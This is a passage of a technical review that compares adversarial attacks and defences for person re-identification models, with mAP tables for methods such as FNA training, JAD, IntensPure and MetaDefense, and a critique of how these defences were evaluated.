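The number of pictures per person depends on how often that person walked past the cameras. Market-1501 has about 17 training images per person on average and Duke about 24, but Zhou and colleagues show that the number varies widely from person to person. Many images are also neighbouring frames of the same video, with the same pose and background, so an extra picture may add little. Zhou and colleagues argue that the uneven counts and the near-duplicate images both bias the model, and that this bias carries over into adversarial training.

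As evidence, they show that accuracy differs greatly from person to person under both ordinary and adversarial training. Even for their own improved model, the mAP per person on Market-1501 has a mean of 67.6% and a standard deviation of 22.7 points. But that mean is close to the model's overall test score, so these appear to be the people in the test set. None of them were in the training data, so their low scores cannot come directly from having had few training images. Some people are harder to match because they wear common clothes or because other pedestrians block the view.

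The way the program fills its batches also weakens the argument about the number of images per person. Each batch contains four images of each of 16 people, so someone with 50 images contributes no more to a batch than someone with five. But the person with five still contributes nearly the same four every time, and perturbations of similar images are likely to be similar too.

We can only tell whether the imbalance in the training data causes the weakness by changing it. When Zhou and colleagues added generated images to even out the data, mAP under FNA rose by 1.5 points on Market-1501 and 1.1 on Duke, while under SMA it rose by 0.4 on Market-1501 and fell by 1.0 on Duke. Either the imbalance explains little of the weakness or generated images are a poor substitute for real ones. The imbalance is well documented, but its measured effects on robustness have been small.

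### The price on clean images

The loss of accuracy on clean images is the best measured of these problems and, on some datasets, the largest. It also limits robustness, because a model that cannot find the right person in clean images is unlikely to do so under attack. Zhou and colleagues report the following mAP percentages for a ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training on FNA. The attack has a budget of 8.

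| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Defended, under FNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 78.49 | 67.20 | 28.38 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 68.83 | 54.47 | 23.76 |
| CUHK03 | 42.98 | 19.55 | 4.39 |
| MSMT17 | 48.10 | 18.78 | 8.67 |

On Market-1501, the defence lowers performance on clean images by 11 points, and the attack lowers it by a further 39. On MSMT17, the defence causes the larger loss, 29 points, and the attack removes another ten. Rank-1 accuracy on clean MSMT17 images falls from 76.6% to 42.8%, so the defended system's first result is wrong in more than half of searches even without an attack. A deeper network does not prevent this loss. On Market-1501, the defence reduces ResNet-101 from 86.06% to 69.64% on clean images, only 2.4 points above the defended ResNet-50.

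One possible reason is that re-ID depends on small differences. A classifier can tell a ship from a horse by cues that survive any perturbation within the budget, while two strangers in dark coats may differ only in a collar or a bag strap. Training a model to rely less on faint detail therefore harms re-ID more. This would explain why performance drops most on the harder datasets, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

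Part of the loss may come from the training settings rather than from adversarial training itself. In one group's experiments on Market-1501, the FNA-trained model had 67.06% mAP on clean images and 30.72% under FNA when trained with 32 images per batch, but 57.51% and 23.12% with 256. If every run made the same 120 passes through the data, the run with large batches updated its weights an eighth as often and may have stopped too early. This difference of seven to ten points is larger than any effect the group measured under FNA on Market-1501 for the other explanations.

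Whether the defence is worth its loss of mAP on clean queries depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share $q$ of all queries carry an FNA perturbation, and the operator cares about the average mAP. On Market-1501, the undefended model averages $78.49(1-q)+0.20q$ and the defended one $67.20(1-q)+28.38q$, so the defended model is better only if $q$ exceeds about 29%. On MSMT17, where the undefended model has 0.13% mAP under FNA, the threshold is about 77%. But average mAP weights every search equally, and an operator may accept many poorer results in routine searches to avoid missing the one person who has a reason to attack the system.

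## Can a defence rely on image cues that survive the perturbation?

Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to perturbations but much less accurate on clean images. Another approach is to make the system rely on an image cue that the perturbation leaves largely intact, such as the outline of the body. A filter that removes the perturbation before the image reaches the encoder has the same aim of feature invariance, which means that a person's feature should change little when an attacker perturbs the image.

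### How invariant does a feature have to be?

For an image $x$ and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the furthest an attacker can move the feature is

$$r(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\bigr).$$

A smaller $r$ means a more invariant feature, but not necessarily a useful one. An encoder that gives every image the same feature has an $r$ of zero and cannot rank anything. Dividing all features by ten makes $r$ ten times smaller without changing any Euclidean ranking. Invariance is useful only if the features also discriminate, meaning that different people's features stay apart.

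The triangle inequality shows how far apart they have to be. Suppose a clean query is at distance $a$ from a correct match and at a larger distance $b$ from a wrong one. If the attack moves the query's feature by at most $r$, the correct match ends up no further away than $a+r$, and the wrong one no nearer than $b-r$. The correct match therefore stays ahead whenever

$$b-a>2r .$$

Suppose the correct match is at distance $a=0.6$ from the query and the wrong one is at $b=1.0$, and the perturbation can change each distance by at most $r$. The correct match stays closer for any $r$ below 0.2. If $r$ is 0.15, the correct match is at most 0.75 away and the wrong one at least 0.85. If $r$ is 0.25, the correct match may be 0.85 away and the wrong one 0.75, so their order can flip.

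This worst case only occurs if the query lies on the line between the two gallery features, so that moving away from one means moving towards the other. With the Euclidean distance, the order flips when the query crosses the plane halfway between them. This plane is $(b^2-a^2)/(2c)$ from the query if the gallery features are $c$ apart. With $c=1.0$, the attack has to move the query by 0.32 instead of 0.2.

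The first result stays correct if the nearest correct match remains closer to the query than the nearest wrong one, but perfect average precision requires every correct match to remain closer. Let $r$ be the furthest a perturbation can move an image's features. If the attacker perturbs both the query and the gallery, each distance can change by $2r$, so the gap between correct and wrong matches must exceed $4r$. The gap is at least 0.3 wherever the triplet loss reaches zero. That is enough for any $r$ below 0.15 if only the query is perturbed, but it applies only to people in the training set.

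Running an attack is the only way to estimate $r$, as it is for the inner maximum in adversarial training. Accuracy under a given attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

### Invariance to cameras is not invariance to attacks

Ordinary training already makes features fairly stable when the camera, pose or lighting changes. These changes alter most pixels by far more than 8 steps out of 255, yet the undefended ResNet-50 of Zhou and colleagues usually still matches people correctly. FNA makes the same model fail almost completely with a much smaller change, because the attacker picks one to which the encoder is especially sensitive.

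The terms researchers use can hide this difference. *Adversarial Self-Attack Defense and Spatial-Temporal Relation Mining* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats changes of view, pose, background and camera type as adversarial perturbations. One module brings out these influences in the features until an identity classifier can no longer tell people apart, and another learns to identify people despite them. Together they raised mAP from 43.23% to 46.09% in searches of ordinary video using infrared video. Li and colleagues tested no images altered by an attacker, so the gain is in matching across cameras, not in robustness to attack.

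Zhou and colleagues separate the aim of learning features that a clean image shares with its attacked copy from the aim of learning features that generalise to people outside the training set. They use a discriminator to encourage the shared features.

### Colour, outline and repeated scaling

In *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, Gong, Huang and Chen (2022) concluded from only a few example images that a defence has to protect both colour and outline. In one example, an undefended model correctly matched a pedestrian in a blue-grey striped top and greyish trousers, but under attack it returned people in clothes of other colours. When they attacked a model trained to tolerate colour changes, the perturbation seemed to damage the body's outline more.

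*IntensPure* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains a more systematic test. Lee and colleagues divided images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and described each block by 64 frequency values. Low frequencies capture broad areas of brightness and colour, while high frequencies capture fine detail. They then replaced the values of clean images with those of attacked ones, starting with the highest frequencies. Rank-1 accuracy changed little when they replaced the 58 highest, but fell sharply when they also replaced the six lowest. This fits the idea that attacks work through broad colour changes, although they did not test replacing the low frequencies alone.

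Gong and colleagues also designed an attack on colour, the local transformation attack (LTA). It resembles SMA, but pushes the image's feature away from that of a copy in which a random rectangle is grey, and makes a new copy at every step. On Market-1501, LTA lowered mAP to 9.6%, compared with 11.1% for SMA. When LTA used the same grey copy at every step, mAP was 11.0%. Most of LTA's small advantage therefore comes from varying the copies, so the advantage is weak evidence that colour is special.

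The joint adversarial defence (JAD) changes both training and testing. During training, it alters some images but keeps their identity labels. It makes a greyscale version of an image, then creates a sketch version by inverting the greyscale image, blurring it and blending it with the greyscale original. Channel fusion then keeps one or two of the original image's red, green and blue channels and fills the remaining places with grey or sketch channels, in random order. A red coat may turn green or grey but keep its outline, so the model learns to rely less on colour.

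The program also uses standard augmentations, such as changes of contrast. Too much variety made the model overfit, so one further step changes only a random rectangle of the image. Each kind of change is applied with a probability of 5% or 10%, so most images stay unchanged. JAD uses no attacked images, so it doesn't need to run an attack on every batch.

Market-1501 crops measure 128 by 64 pixels, and the encoder takes them at 256 by 128. At test time, JAD shrinks each crop to 110 by 50, enlarges it to 220 by 100, shrinks it to 110 by 50 again, and then scales it to the encoder's size. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so if the attacker raised one pixel by 5 and lowered the next by 5, the two changes largely cancel, while the edge of a coat remains. But a perturbation that raises a whole patch by 5 also remains, and the frequency test suggests that such broad changes account for most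 of the attack's effect.

The next table gives mAP, in per cent, under white-box attacks on the query. Each attack has a budget of 5 and takes 15 steps of size 1. "Single guide" is again the iterative attack of Bai and colleagues.

| Attack | Market-1501, undefended | Market-1501, JAD | Duke, undefended | Duke, JAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 57.8 |
| Single guide | 4.3 | 27.8 | 5.8 | 16.3 |
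| SMA | 11.1 | 60.1 | 10.4 | 39.5 |
| LTA | 9.6 | 41.1 | 9.2 | 27.6 |

JAD loses little accuracy on clean images, and under SMA it keeps about twice the mAP that Bouniot and colleagues reported for GOAT with the same budget and number of steps. Under the single-guide attack, the two defences are almost level, at 27.8% and 26.33%. The gap between SMA and the single-guide attack is 32 points on JAD but only seven on the undefended model, which is a reason for caution. SMA starts from a very weak gradient, so a defence could hinder it without making the features much more stable. Gong and colleagues did not attack JAD with FNA, which would have been a harder test.

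They also added the parts of the defence one at a time. The resulting mAP figures for Market-1501 are higher because they include re-ranking, which revises the order of the search results using each image's neighbours.

| Defence | No attack | Single guide | SMA | LTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 |
| Channel fusion only | 85.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 18.5 |
| All training changes | 85.6 | 28.7 | 57.1 | 27.6 |
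| Training changes and scaling | 85.0 | 56.8 | 80.3 | 63.9 |

Mixing the channels has little effect on its own. The full set of training changes helps a great deal under SMA, but under the other two attacks most of the improvement comes from scaling at test time. Scaling also helps a model with ordinary training, raising its mAP under LTA from 16.1% to 33.1%. (Another table in the paper lists 69.5% instead of 63.9% for the complete defence under LTA, so differences of a few points may not mean much.)

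JAD did better against perturbations made on another model. Gong and colleagues generated perturbations with MisRank on a ResNet-50 and applied them to a DenseNet. Without re-ranking, mAP was 15.8% for the undefended DenseNet, 46.4% with GOAT and 60.7% with JAD. An attacker without access to the model may not know about the scaling either, so this test is closer to the conditions in which JAD could be useful.

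### When the attacker takes the defence into account

An adaptive attack includes the defence in its own optimisation. If a filter $g$ processes every image before the encoder, the attacker looks for a perturbation that still works after filtering:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\bigl(f(g(x+\delta)),\,f(g(x))\bigr).$$

An attacker can easily account for image scaling. Common scaling methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so the attacker can compute gradients through the scaling step. The attacker can then avoid using the perturbation budget on fine detail that scaling would remove.

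Other filters block the gradient. Rounding is a simple example, because a tiny change to a colour value usually leaves the rounded value as it was. The gradient is then zero, and an attack that follows it goes nowhere, even though harmful perturbations still exist. This is gradient masking: the defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients without making the model robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around it. The attack program runs the image through the real filter, but computes the gradient as if the filter had returned the image unchanged:

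$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

The approximation works because a useful filter has to leave the image looking much the same. If the filter is random, the program averages the gradient over many random versions of the image, so that the perturbation works on most of them.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image-classifier defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on blocked or unreliable gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. A defence that transformed the input image and another that resized and padded it at random both fell to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training, which does not depend on gradient masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

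Gong and colleagues argue that randomly varying the image sizes would let JAD withstand an attacker who knows about the scaling, and they cite the random-resizing defence in support. They did not test this claim, and Athalye and colleagues had defeated that defence four years earlier. Until someone tests JAD against an attack computed through the scaling, the protection that the scaling adds remains unproven.

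Signs of gradient masking include one-step attacks beating multi-step attacks, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, a larger perturbation budget doing no more damage, and an unlimited budget failing to defeat the model. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still depend on masking.

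### Filters that need no retraining

Bit squeezing and median smoothing are two older filters that can be placed in front of any model. Bit squeezing rounds colour values to fewer levels. With 32 levels instead of 256, for example, every value from 112 to 119 becomes 112. A change of 2 often disappears, but a change of 8 always moves the value to the next level. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated outliers and keeps edges sharp.

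Zhou and colleagues took their results for both filters from the paper that introduced DAS, the adversarial training method with a varying budget. The table shows mAP, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 with an attack budget of 8.

| Filter | No attack | Single guide | SMA | FNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.49 | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Bit squeezing | 77.46 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Median smoothing | 78.55 | 3.77 | 3.57 | 0.68 |
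| Both | 77.22 | 6.31 | 6.98 | 1.33 |

The filters barely reduce accuracy on clean images, but they give almost no protection against the attacks. With both applied, the right person ranks first for only 2.08% of queries under FNA. Results on Duke are similar, with 0.58% mAP under FNA and 6.36% under SMA.

Zhou and colleagues do not say whether these attacks took the filters into account. The attacker cannot have followed the exact gradient through the rounding, because FNA would then have left the image unchanged and mAP would have stayed near 77%. If the attack ignored the filters, one that accounted for them could lower the scores further, but the scores are already so low that they could not fall much.

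### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds enough noise to an image to mask the perturbation and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. This also removes real detail that re-ID needs. When Lee and colleagues used DiffPure on clean Market-1501 queries, rank-1 accuracy fell from 88.84% to 74.73%.

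IntensPure estimates how strong the attack is, then cleans the image only as much as necessary. The estimate relies on an attribute recogniser, a network that predicts visible properties of a person, such as whether they carry a backpack. Attacks on re-ID barely affected the recogniser's accuracy. If the query shows a man with a backpack but the ten nearest gallery images show people without one, the ranking is probably wrong.

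The estimator compares the attributes of the query with those of the ten most similar and the ten least similar gallery images. It also measures how similar the features in each group are to one another, and how similar the query is to the nearest ten. A small network converts these measurements into an estimate of the perturbation budget. Its average error was about 0.8 steps out of 255 for the two attacks it was trained on and 1.1 for MetaAttack, the universal attack of Yang and colleagues, which was not in its training data.

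IntensPure uses this estimate to set the number of diffusion steps. It cleans only the six lowest frequencies in each block, the ones that mattered most in the frequency test, which reduces the data to about 9% of the original. After rebuilding the image, it caps the change to each colour value at the estimated budget. If the estimate is zero, the image stays unchanged.

The table gives rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501, in per cent, with an attack budget of 8. Metric-FGSM is the one-step attack of Bai and colleagues.

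| Defence | No attack | Metric-FGSM | MisRank | MetaAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.84 | 20.86 | 29.63 | 38.69 |
| DiffPure | 74.73 | 51.54 | 52.02 | 66.33 |
| IntensPure | 88.36 | 66.65 | 74.52 | 74.52 |

IntensPure performs much better than DiffPure and loses only half a point on clean images. At a perturbation budget of 16, it still ranks the right person first for 50% to 66% of queries, depending on the attack. It takes 64 milliseconds with a single diffusion step, compared with 366 for DiffPure.

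But these attacks are fairly weak. All three leave the undefended model with at least 20% rank-1 accuracy, whereas FNA left Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-50 with 0.17% at the same budget. The attacker also knows only the re-ID model, and the main experiments include no attack computed through the estimator and the diffusion model. An adaptive attacker might bypass the diffusion model with a perturbation that also makes the estimator return zero, because IntensPure would then pass the attacked image on unchanged. The attribute recogniser may have withstood the attacks only because none targeted it.

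Adaptive tests on image classifiers show that DiffPure gives some protection, but much less than the first tests suggested. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual white-box attacks, often designed for adversarial training, were the most effective against diffusion-based filters. In the original tests, DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 71.29%, and their procedure lowered it to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack that computes the full gradient through the diffusion process and averages it over many random runs. This attack lowered accuracy to 45.83% on 512 test images.

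### Detecting the attack instead

A system can also leave the image unchanged and warn the operator that someone may have altered it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency*, built a detector for attacked queries. It relies on the fact that the top results for a clean query usually resemble the query, resemble one another, and overlap with the top results of other re-ID models. An attack tends to disturb all three.

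The detector runs each query through several re-ID models and takes the top 15 results from each. For each model, it records the 15 similarities between the query and the results and the 105 similarities between pairs of results. It also counts how many of the other models returned each result. With four models, this gives 540 numbers, which a small network uses to classify the query as clean or attacked.

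On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked queries, the detector's accuracy against MisRank was 98.5% on Market-1501 and 95.3% on Duke. Simply counting the results that all the models shared gave 91.7% on Market-1501. Using only the system's own model gave 95.2%, so the additional models help but are not essential.

These figures look less impressive if attacks are rare. If one query in 1,000 is an attack and the detector is wrong 1.5% of the time on both clean and attacked queries, then among 100,000 queries it would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,500 false alarms. Only 6% of its warnings would be correct. Clean queries may also look suspicious if the person never passed the cameras, because the top results then show various strangers. The usual benchmarks do not include this case.

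Unlike Gong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. One tried to mislead the re-ID model while keeping the three patterns looking normal. It lowered the detector's accuracy by 1.3 points when the attacker had access only to the target model, and by 3.5 points with access to all the models. However, the overlap between models is a count of shared images, which has no useful gradient, so the part of the attack that targeted this overlap may have had little effect unless Wang and colleagues approximated the count.

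The other attack was designed to make all the models return the same wrong person, which would remove the disagreement between them. It succeeded for only 211 of 3,368 queries, and the detector caught 88.6% of those. About 24 queries, or 0.7% of the total, therefore fooled every model and escaped detection. This is the best evidence that any of these defences can withstand an attacker who knows about it. However, Wang and colleagues found it hard to steer several models towards the same person, and a better method would produce more undetected attacks.

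## Can a defence hold against attacks it was not trained on?

An operator cannot know in advance which attack someone will use, so a defence that resists only the attack it was trained on is of limited value. Bouniot and colleagues found that some resistance does carry over when they tested their FNA-trained model under SMA. In 2022, Yang and colleagues proposed MetaDefense, which explicitly trains for this carry-over, together with the universal attack MetaAttack. MetaDefense uses the same kind of meta-learning as MetaAttack, testing each trial update on a second set of data, but trains the re-ID model instead of the attack.

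### A trial update before the real one

Write $w$ for the model's weights, $L_{tr}$ for the loss on the first set and $L_{te}$ for the loss on the second. Each round computes

$$w'=w-\alpha\nabla L_{tr}(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\alpha\nabla_w\bigl[L_{tr}(w)+L_{te}(w')\bigr].$$

The program takes a trial step that lowers the training loss and measures the test loss at the trial weights $w'$. It then goes back to the original weights and takes the real step, which lowers the sum of the two losses.

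Suppose the model has a single weight $\theta$, currently 0, with training loss $(\theta-1)^2$, test loss $(\theta-2)^2$ and a step size of 0.1. The gradient of the training loss is −2, so the trial value is 0.2. At that value the gradient of the test loss is 2(0.2 − 2) = −3.6. The real update is made to $\theta$, and the trial value, $0.8\theta+0.2$, moves only 0.8 times as far as $\theta$ does, so the test loss contributes 0.8 × (−3.6) = −2.88. Adding the −2 from the training loss gives a combined gradient of −4.88, and the real update moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.488.

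Ordinary training on both losses at once would have a gradient of −6 here. The two methods reach almost the same value, 1.49 with the trial step and 1.5 without it, because they can't differ much when there is only one weight.

With many weights, the difference can matter more. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, show that for small steps the combined loss is roughly

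$$L_{tr}(w)+L_{te}(w)-\alpha\,\nabla L_{tr}(w)\cdot\nabla L_{te}(w).$$

The first two terms are the ordinary training losses on the mixed data. The last term lowers the total loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they conflict. For example, gradients of (−2, 3) and (−2, −3) have a dot product of 4 − 9 = −5, so the last term raises the loss. Training therefore favours weights where a step that helps on one set also helps on the other.

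### MetaDefense

MetaDefense uses two sets of pictures, real ones from Market-1501 or Duke and computer-generated pedestrians from PersonX. It starts with a trained re-ID model and a finished MetaAttack, which stays fixed throughout. In each round, it draws 64 real pictures, makes attacked copies of 32 of them, and uses the identity and triplet losses on all 96 to make a trial update to the model. It tests that update by computing the same losses on 64 PersonX pictures and attacked copies of 32 of them, then makes the actual update.

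The triplet loss selects its hardest examples from clean and attacked images together, so it can pull a person's clean and attacked images closer to each other. It matters more for robustness than the identity loss. Under MetaAttack on Market-1501, mAP was 26.1% with the triplet loss alone, 15.4% with the identity loss alone, and 31.7% with both.

As in MetaAttack, PersonX serves to penalise updates that exploit a peculiarity of the real dataset. For example, a defence that relied on the colours recorded by Market-1501's six cameras would do badly when tested on PersonX. The model has to learn features that resist the attack on both real and synthetic images, and such features may also resist other attacks.

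The people and scenery differ between the real and the computer-generated pictures, but the test uses the same attack on both. A model that learned to ignore this particular perturbation, whatever the background, would pass the test and could still fail against a different attack.

### Scores with and without an attack

Yang and colleagues trained three versions of MetaDefense, one on the colour shift from MetaAttack, one on the additive perturbation, and one on the full attack. The table gives mAP in per cent. All the models are IDE, and every attack has a budget of 8.

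| Attack on the query | Market, undefended | Market, trained on colour | Market, trained on additive | Market, trained on both | Duke, undefended | Duke, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 75.5 | 66.7 | 56.2 |
| Colour shift | 18.1 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 12.1 | 36.7 |
| Additive | 0.6 | 19.1 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 1.1 | 39.6 |
| Full MetaAttack | 0.4 | 7.6 | 25.9 | 31.7 | 0.6 | 24.9 |
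| MisRank | 19.2 | 71.7 | 64.5 | 72.1 | 19.9 | 53.9 |
| SMA | 0.2 | 25.4 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 0.2 | 35.3 |
| UAP-Retrieval | 3.6 | 25.3 | 43.6 | 49.3 | 4.2 | 39.0 |

The version trained on the full attack does well against MisRank, SMA and UAP-Retrieval, three attacks it was not trained on. It does worse against the attack it was trained on, with the right person ranked first for 43.1% of Market-1501 queries. On clean images it loses 2.7 points of mAP on Market-1501 and 10.5 on Duke, although Yang and colleagues describe the defended models as similar to ordinary ones.

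They also compared MetaDefense with a model trained on SMA. Under SMA itself, the SMA-trained model had only 10.4% mAP on Market-1501, while MetaDefense had 50.2%. Attacks that neither model trained on give a fairer comparison, and the gap is smaller there. The SMA-trained model had 69.4% under MisRank and 42.6% under UAP-Retrieval, while MetaDefense had 72.1% and 49.3%. On Duke, MetaDefense leads by 7 and 14 points under the same two attacks.

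### How much does meta-learning contribute?

MetaDefense adds extra pictures and a trial update to ordinary adversarial training. To separate the effects of the two, Yang and colleagues trained four models on MetaAttack. The table gives each model's mAP in per cent. The models were apparently tested against MetaAttack too, because the last row matches the MetaAttack results above.

| Training | Market-1501 | Duke |
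|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| PersonX mixed into the training data | 21.3 | 16.7 |
| Meta-learning, tested on MSMT17 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Meta-learning, tested on PersonX | 31.7 | 24.9 |

Mixing in the PersonX pictures without meta-learning adds about 11 points on each of Market-1501 and Duke. Meta-learning adds a further 10.4 points on Market-1501 and 8.2 on Duke.

In the test step, the real pictures of MSMT17 worked less well than the computer-generated pictures of PersonX. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning*, had argued for using computer-generated pictures because they cover more kinds of variation and avoid the biases of real datasets. The result fits that argument, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

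The comparison covers only the attack used in training and was not repeated under MisRank, SMA or UAP-Retrieval. The main claim for the method is therefore untested, because the resistance to those attacks could come from the extra pictures or from training on a strong attack, rather than from meta-learning.

Meta-learning also slows training. One pass through the training data took 271 seconds with it and 31 seconds without it. Over the 85 passes that Yang and colleagues used, training would take about 6.4 hours instead of 44 minutes. Meta-learning does not slow searches with the finished model.

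### What counts as an unseen attack?

An attack can be new to the model in several ways, and the defence works better against some than others. MisRank, SMA and UAP-Retrieval are new algorithms, but they all change pixels separately within a budget of 8, as the additive half of MetaAttack does. Good results against them show that the model has not merely memorised one perturbation, but give little evidence of how it performs against attacks that alter the picture in another way.

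The versions trained on only half of MetaAttack, either the additive perturbation or the colour shift, come closer to testing another kind of change. On Market-1501, training on the additive perturbation raised mAP under the colour shift from 18.1% to 43.4%, slightly more than training on the colour shift itself did. Training on the colour shift also raised mAP under the additive perturbation, but only from 0.6% to 19.1%, less than half of what direct training achieved. The results on Duke were similarly uneven. None of the tests included printed patches or changes of shape.

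A larger perturbation budget does much more harm than a new attack algorithm. Under MetaAttack on Market-1501, the defended model had 53.1% mAP at a budget of 4 and 31.7% at 8, the training budget, but only 4.3% at 12. On Duke, it had 9.2% at 12. Yang and colleagues rated perturbations of that size as noticeable, which limits how freely an attacker could use them, but nobody looks at the picture when a system searches automatically. MisRank is an exception. Even at a budget of 16, the defended model kept 67.1% mAP on Market-1501, while the undefended model fell to 4.4%.

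Yang and colleagues also varied the surrogate. They made versions of the full attack on IDE, PCB and AGW models and used each one against the same defended model. "Plain" in the table means an attack made without meta-learning. The figures are mAP in per cent.

| Source of the attack | Market, undefended | Market, defended | Duke, undefended | Duke, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE (used in training) | 0.4 | 31.7 | 0.6 | 24.9 |
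| IDE, plain | 2.3 | 22.0 | 1.6 | 23.5 |
| PCB | 4.4 | 16.9 | 7.0 | 18.5 |
| AGW | 0.5 | 19.6 | 0.6 | 27.3 |

Of the four attacks on Market-1501, the one made on IDE does the most harm to the undefended model and the least to the defended one. The PCB version is the weakest against the undefended model, but the defended model's mAP under it is about half what it is under the training attack. This suggests that the defended model has partly specialised in the perturbation it was trained on. The effect is smaller on Duke, where the AGW version does slightly less harm than the training attack.

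Against weak attacks, a defended model can perform worse than an undefended one. MisRank perturbations made on AGW left the undefended Duke model with 63.6% mAP and the defended one with 57.2%, because the defended model is less accurate to begin with.

Yang and colleagues tested each model only on queries from the dataset it was trained on. Their training method checks every update on a second dataset, so searching in an unfamiliar camera network would have been a natural way to test what that check achieves.

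### Attacks on the defended model itself

Yang and colleagues describe the perturbations as coming from the IDE, PCB and AGW models. They do not report a white-box attack computed on a model protected by MetaDefense.

Two of their results do not fit this description well. The model trained on SMA kept only 10.4% mAP under SMA, and the one given ordinary adversarial training on MetaAttack kept only 10.2% under MetaAttack. The offline defence of Bai and colleagues kept nearly all its mAP against perturbations made on the original model, though at a smaller budget. The low scores would be easier to explain if the attacks had been recomputed for each defended model. But then the IDE version of MetaAttack should have done more harm than the PCB version, which needs no access to the defended model, and it did less on both datasets. The attacks were therefore most likely fixed, at least for MetaAttack.

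This matters because MetaDefense, like offline adversarial training, prepares its attack before training begins, and offline training gave almost no protection when Bouniot and colleagues attacked the defended model directly. The extra pictures and the trial update may make MetaDefense more robust than offline training, and its partial resistance to the PCB and AGW perturbations suggests that they do. Tests with transferred perturbations cannot measure how much more robust it is, because even online adversarial training resists them far better than it resists white-box attacks. There appears to be no published white-box test of MetaDefense, and Zhou and colleagues did not include it in their 2025 comparison.

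### Holding out an attack instead of a dataset

A defence meant to resist unfamiliar attacks could test its trial update on an attack that the update did not use. Zhang and colleagues did this for image classifiers, using a training pool of four attacks: an iterative gradient attack and its momentum version, each with and without a chosen target class. Each round uses three of them for the trial update and the fourth to test it. The model learns to give the attacked image features similar to those that a fixed teacher network extracts from the clean image.

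They then tested the model on attacks from outside the pool. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 57.0% accuracy over the eight versions of these attacks, compared with 53.4% for ordinary adversarial training. Over the four attacks in the pool, the averages were 62.4% and 53.7%, so the advantage was more than twice as large on familiar attacks as on new ones. Several of the new attacks also closely resemble those in the pool, since they follow the same gradient in one step or in many.

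Oddly, the model classified 69.88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after one of the iterative attacks, but only 64.48% of clean images. The attack was therefore not working against the model it was meant to fool. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that they attacked the target model directly, and in another that they generated the attacks on the teacher and kept them fixed. The second account would explain the higher accuracy, and would mean that this defence, too, was tested only against transferred attacks.

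*Generalist++* (2025), also a meta-learning defence for classifiers, uses "unseen" in yet another sense, to mean distortions absent from training, such as blur and changes of brightness. It reports better accuracy on pictures with these distortions than other adversarial training methods. The distortions are not designed to mislead the model, so the result reflects reliability in poor conditions more than resistance to an attacker.

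Zhou and colleagues come closest to a white-box test of meta-learning for re-ID. They make a similar trial update within a single dataset and attack the defended model directly. On Market-1501 at a budget of 8, this step alone raised mAP by 1.1 points under FNA, the attack used in training, and by 1.5 points under SMA, which was not used in training. Yang and colleagues measured a gain of about ten points under a fixed attack, but they used PersonX as a second dataset, so the type of test may not fully explain the difference.

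## How does the dual-invariant defence keep features stable, and what does each part add?

Zhou and colleagues start from metric adversarial training with the Furthest-Negative Attack (FNA) and add four parts. Generated images fill gaps in the training data, and a rescaling step varies the strength of the training perturbations. A second network, the discriminator, pushes the encoder to produce similar features for clean and attacked images. A trial update within each batch should help the features work for people outside the training set.

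"Dual-invariant" means that features should stay stable both under perturbations and when the model moves from training identities to new people. Zhou and colleagues published the method in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. With a ResNet-50 on Market-1501, its four parts together raise mAP under FNA from 28.38% to 31.99% at a budget of 8.

In each training round, the program attacks a batch of 64 pictures with FNA, rescales the perturbations, and updates the discriminator on the clean and attacked features. It then splits the batch, makes the trial update, and finally updates the encoder and identity classifier. Only the encoder is used at test time, so a search takes no longer than with an undefended model.

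### Generated pictures for people with few or similar ones

Before adversarial training begins, the defence adds artificial pictures to the training set. They come from a diffusion model trained on the same re-ID dataset, which takes a person's identity as an input. If person $i$ has $n_i$ pictures, fewer than a threshold $\delta_1$, the model generates $\delta_1-n_i$ more. Zhou and colleagues set $\delta_1$ to about the average number of pictures per person, which is 17 on Market-1501, so someone with five pictures would get 12 new ones.

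Another rule covers people whose pictures come mostly from one camera. It applies when

$$\max_c \frac{n_{i,c}}{n_i}>\delta_2 ,$$

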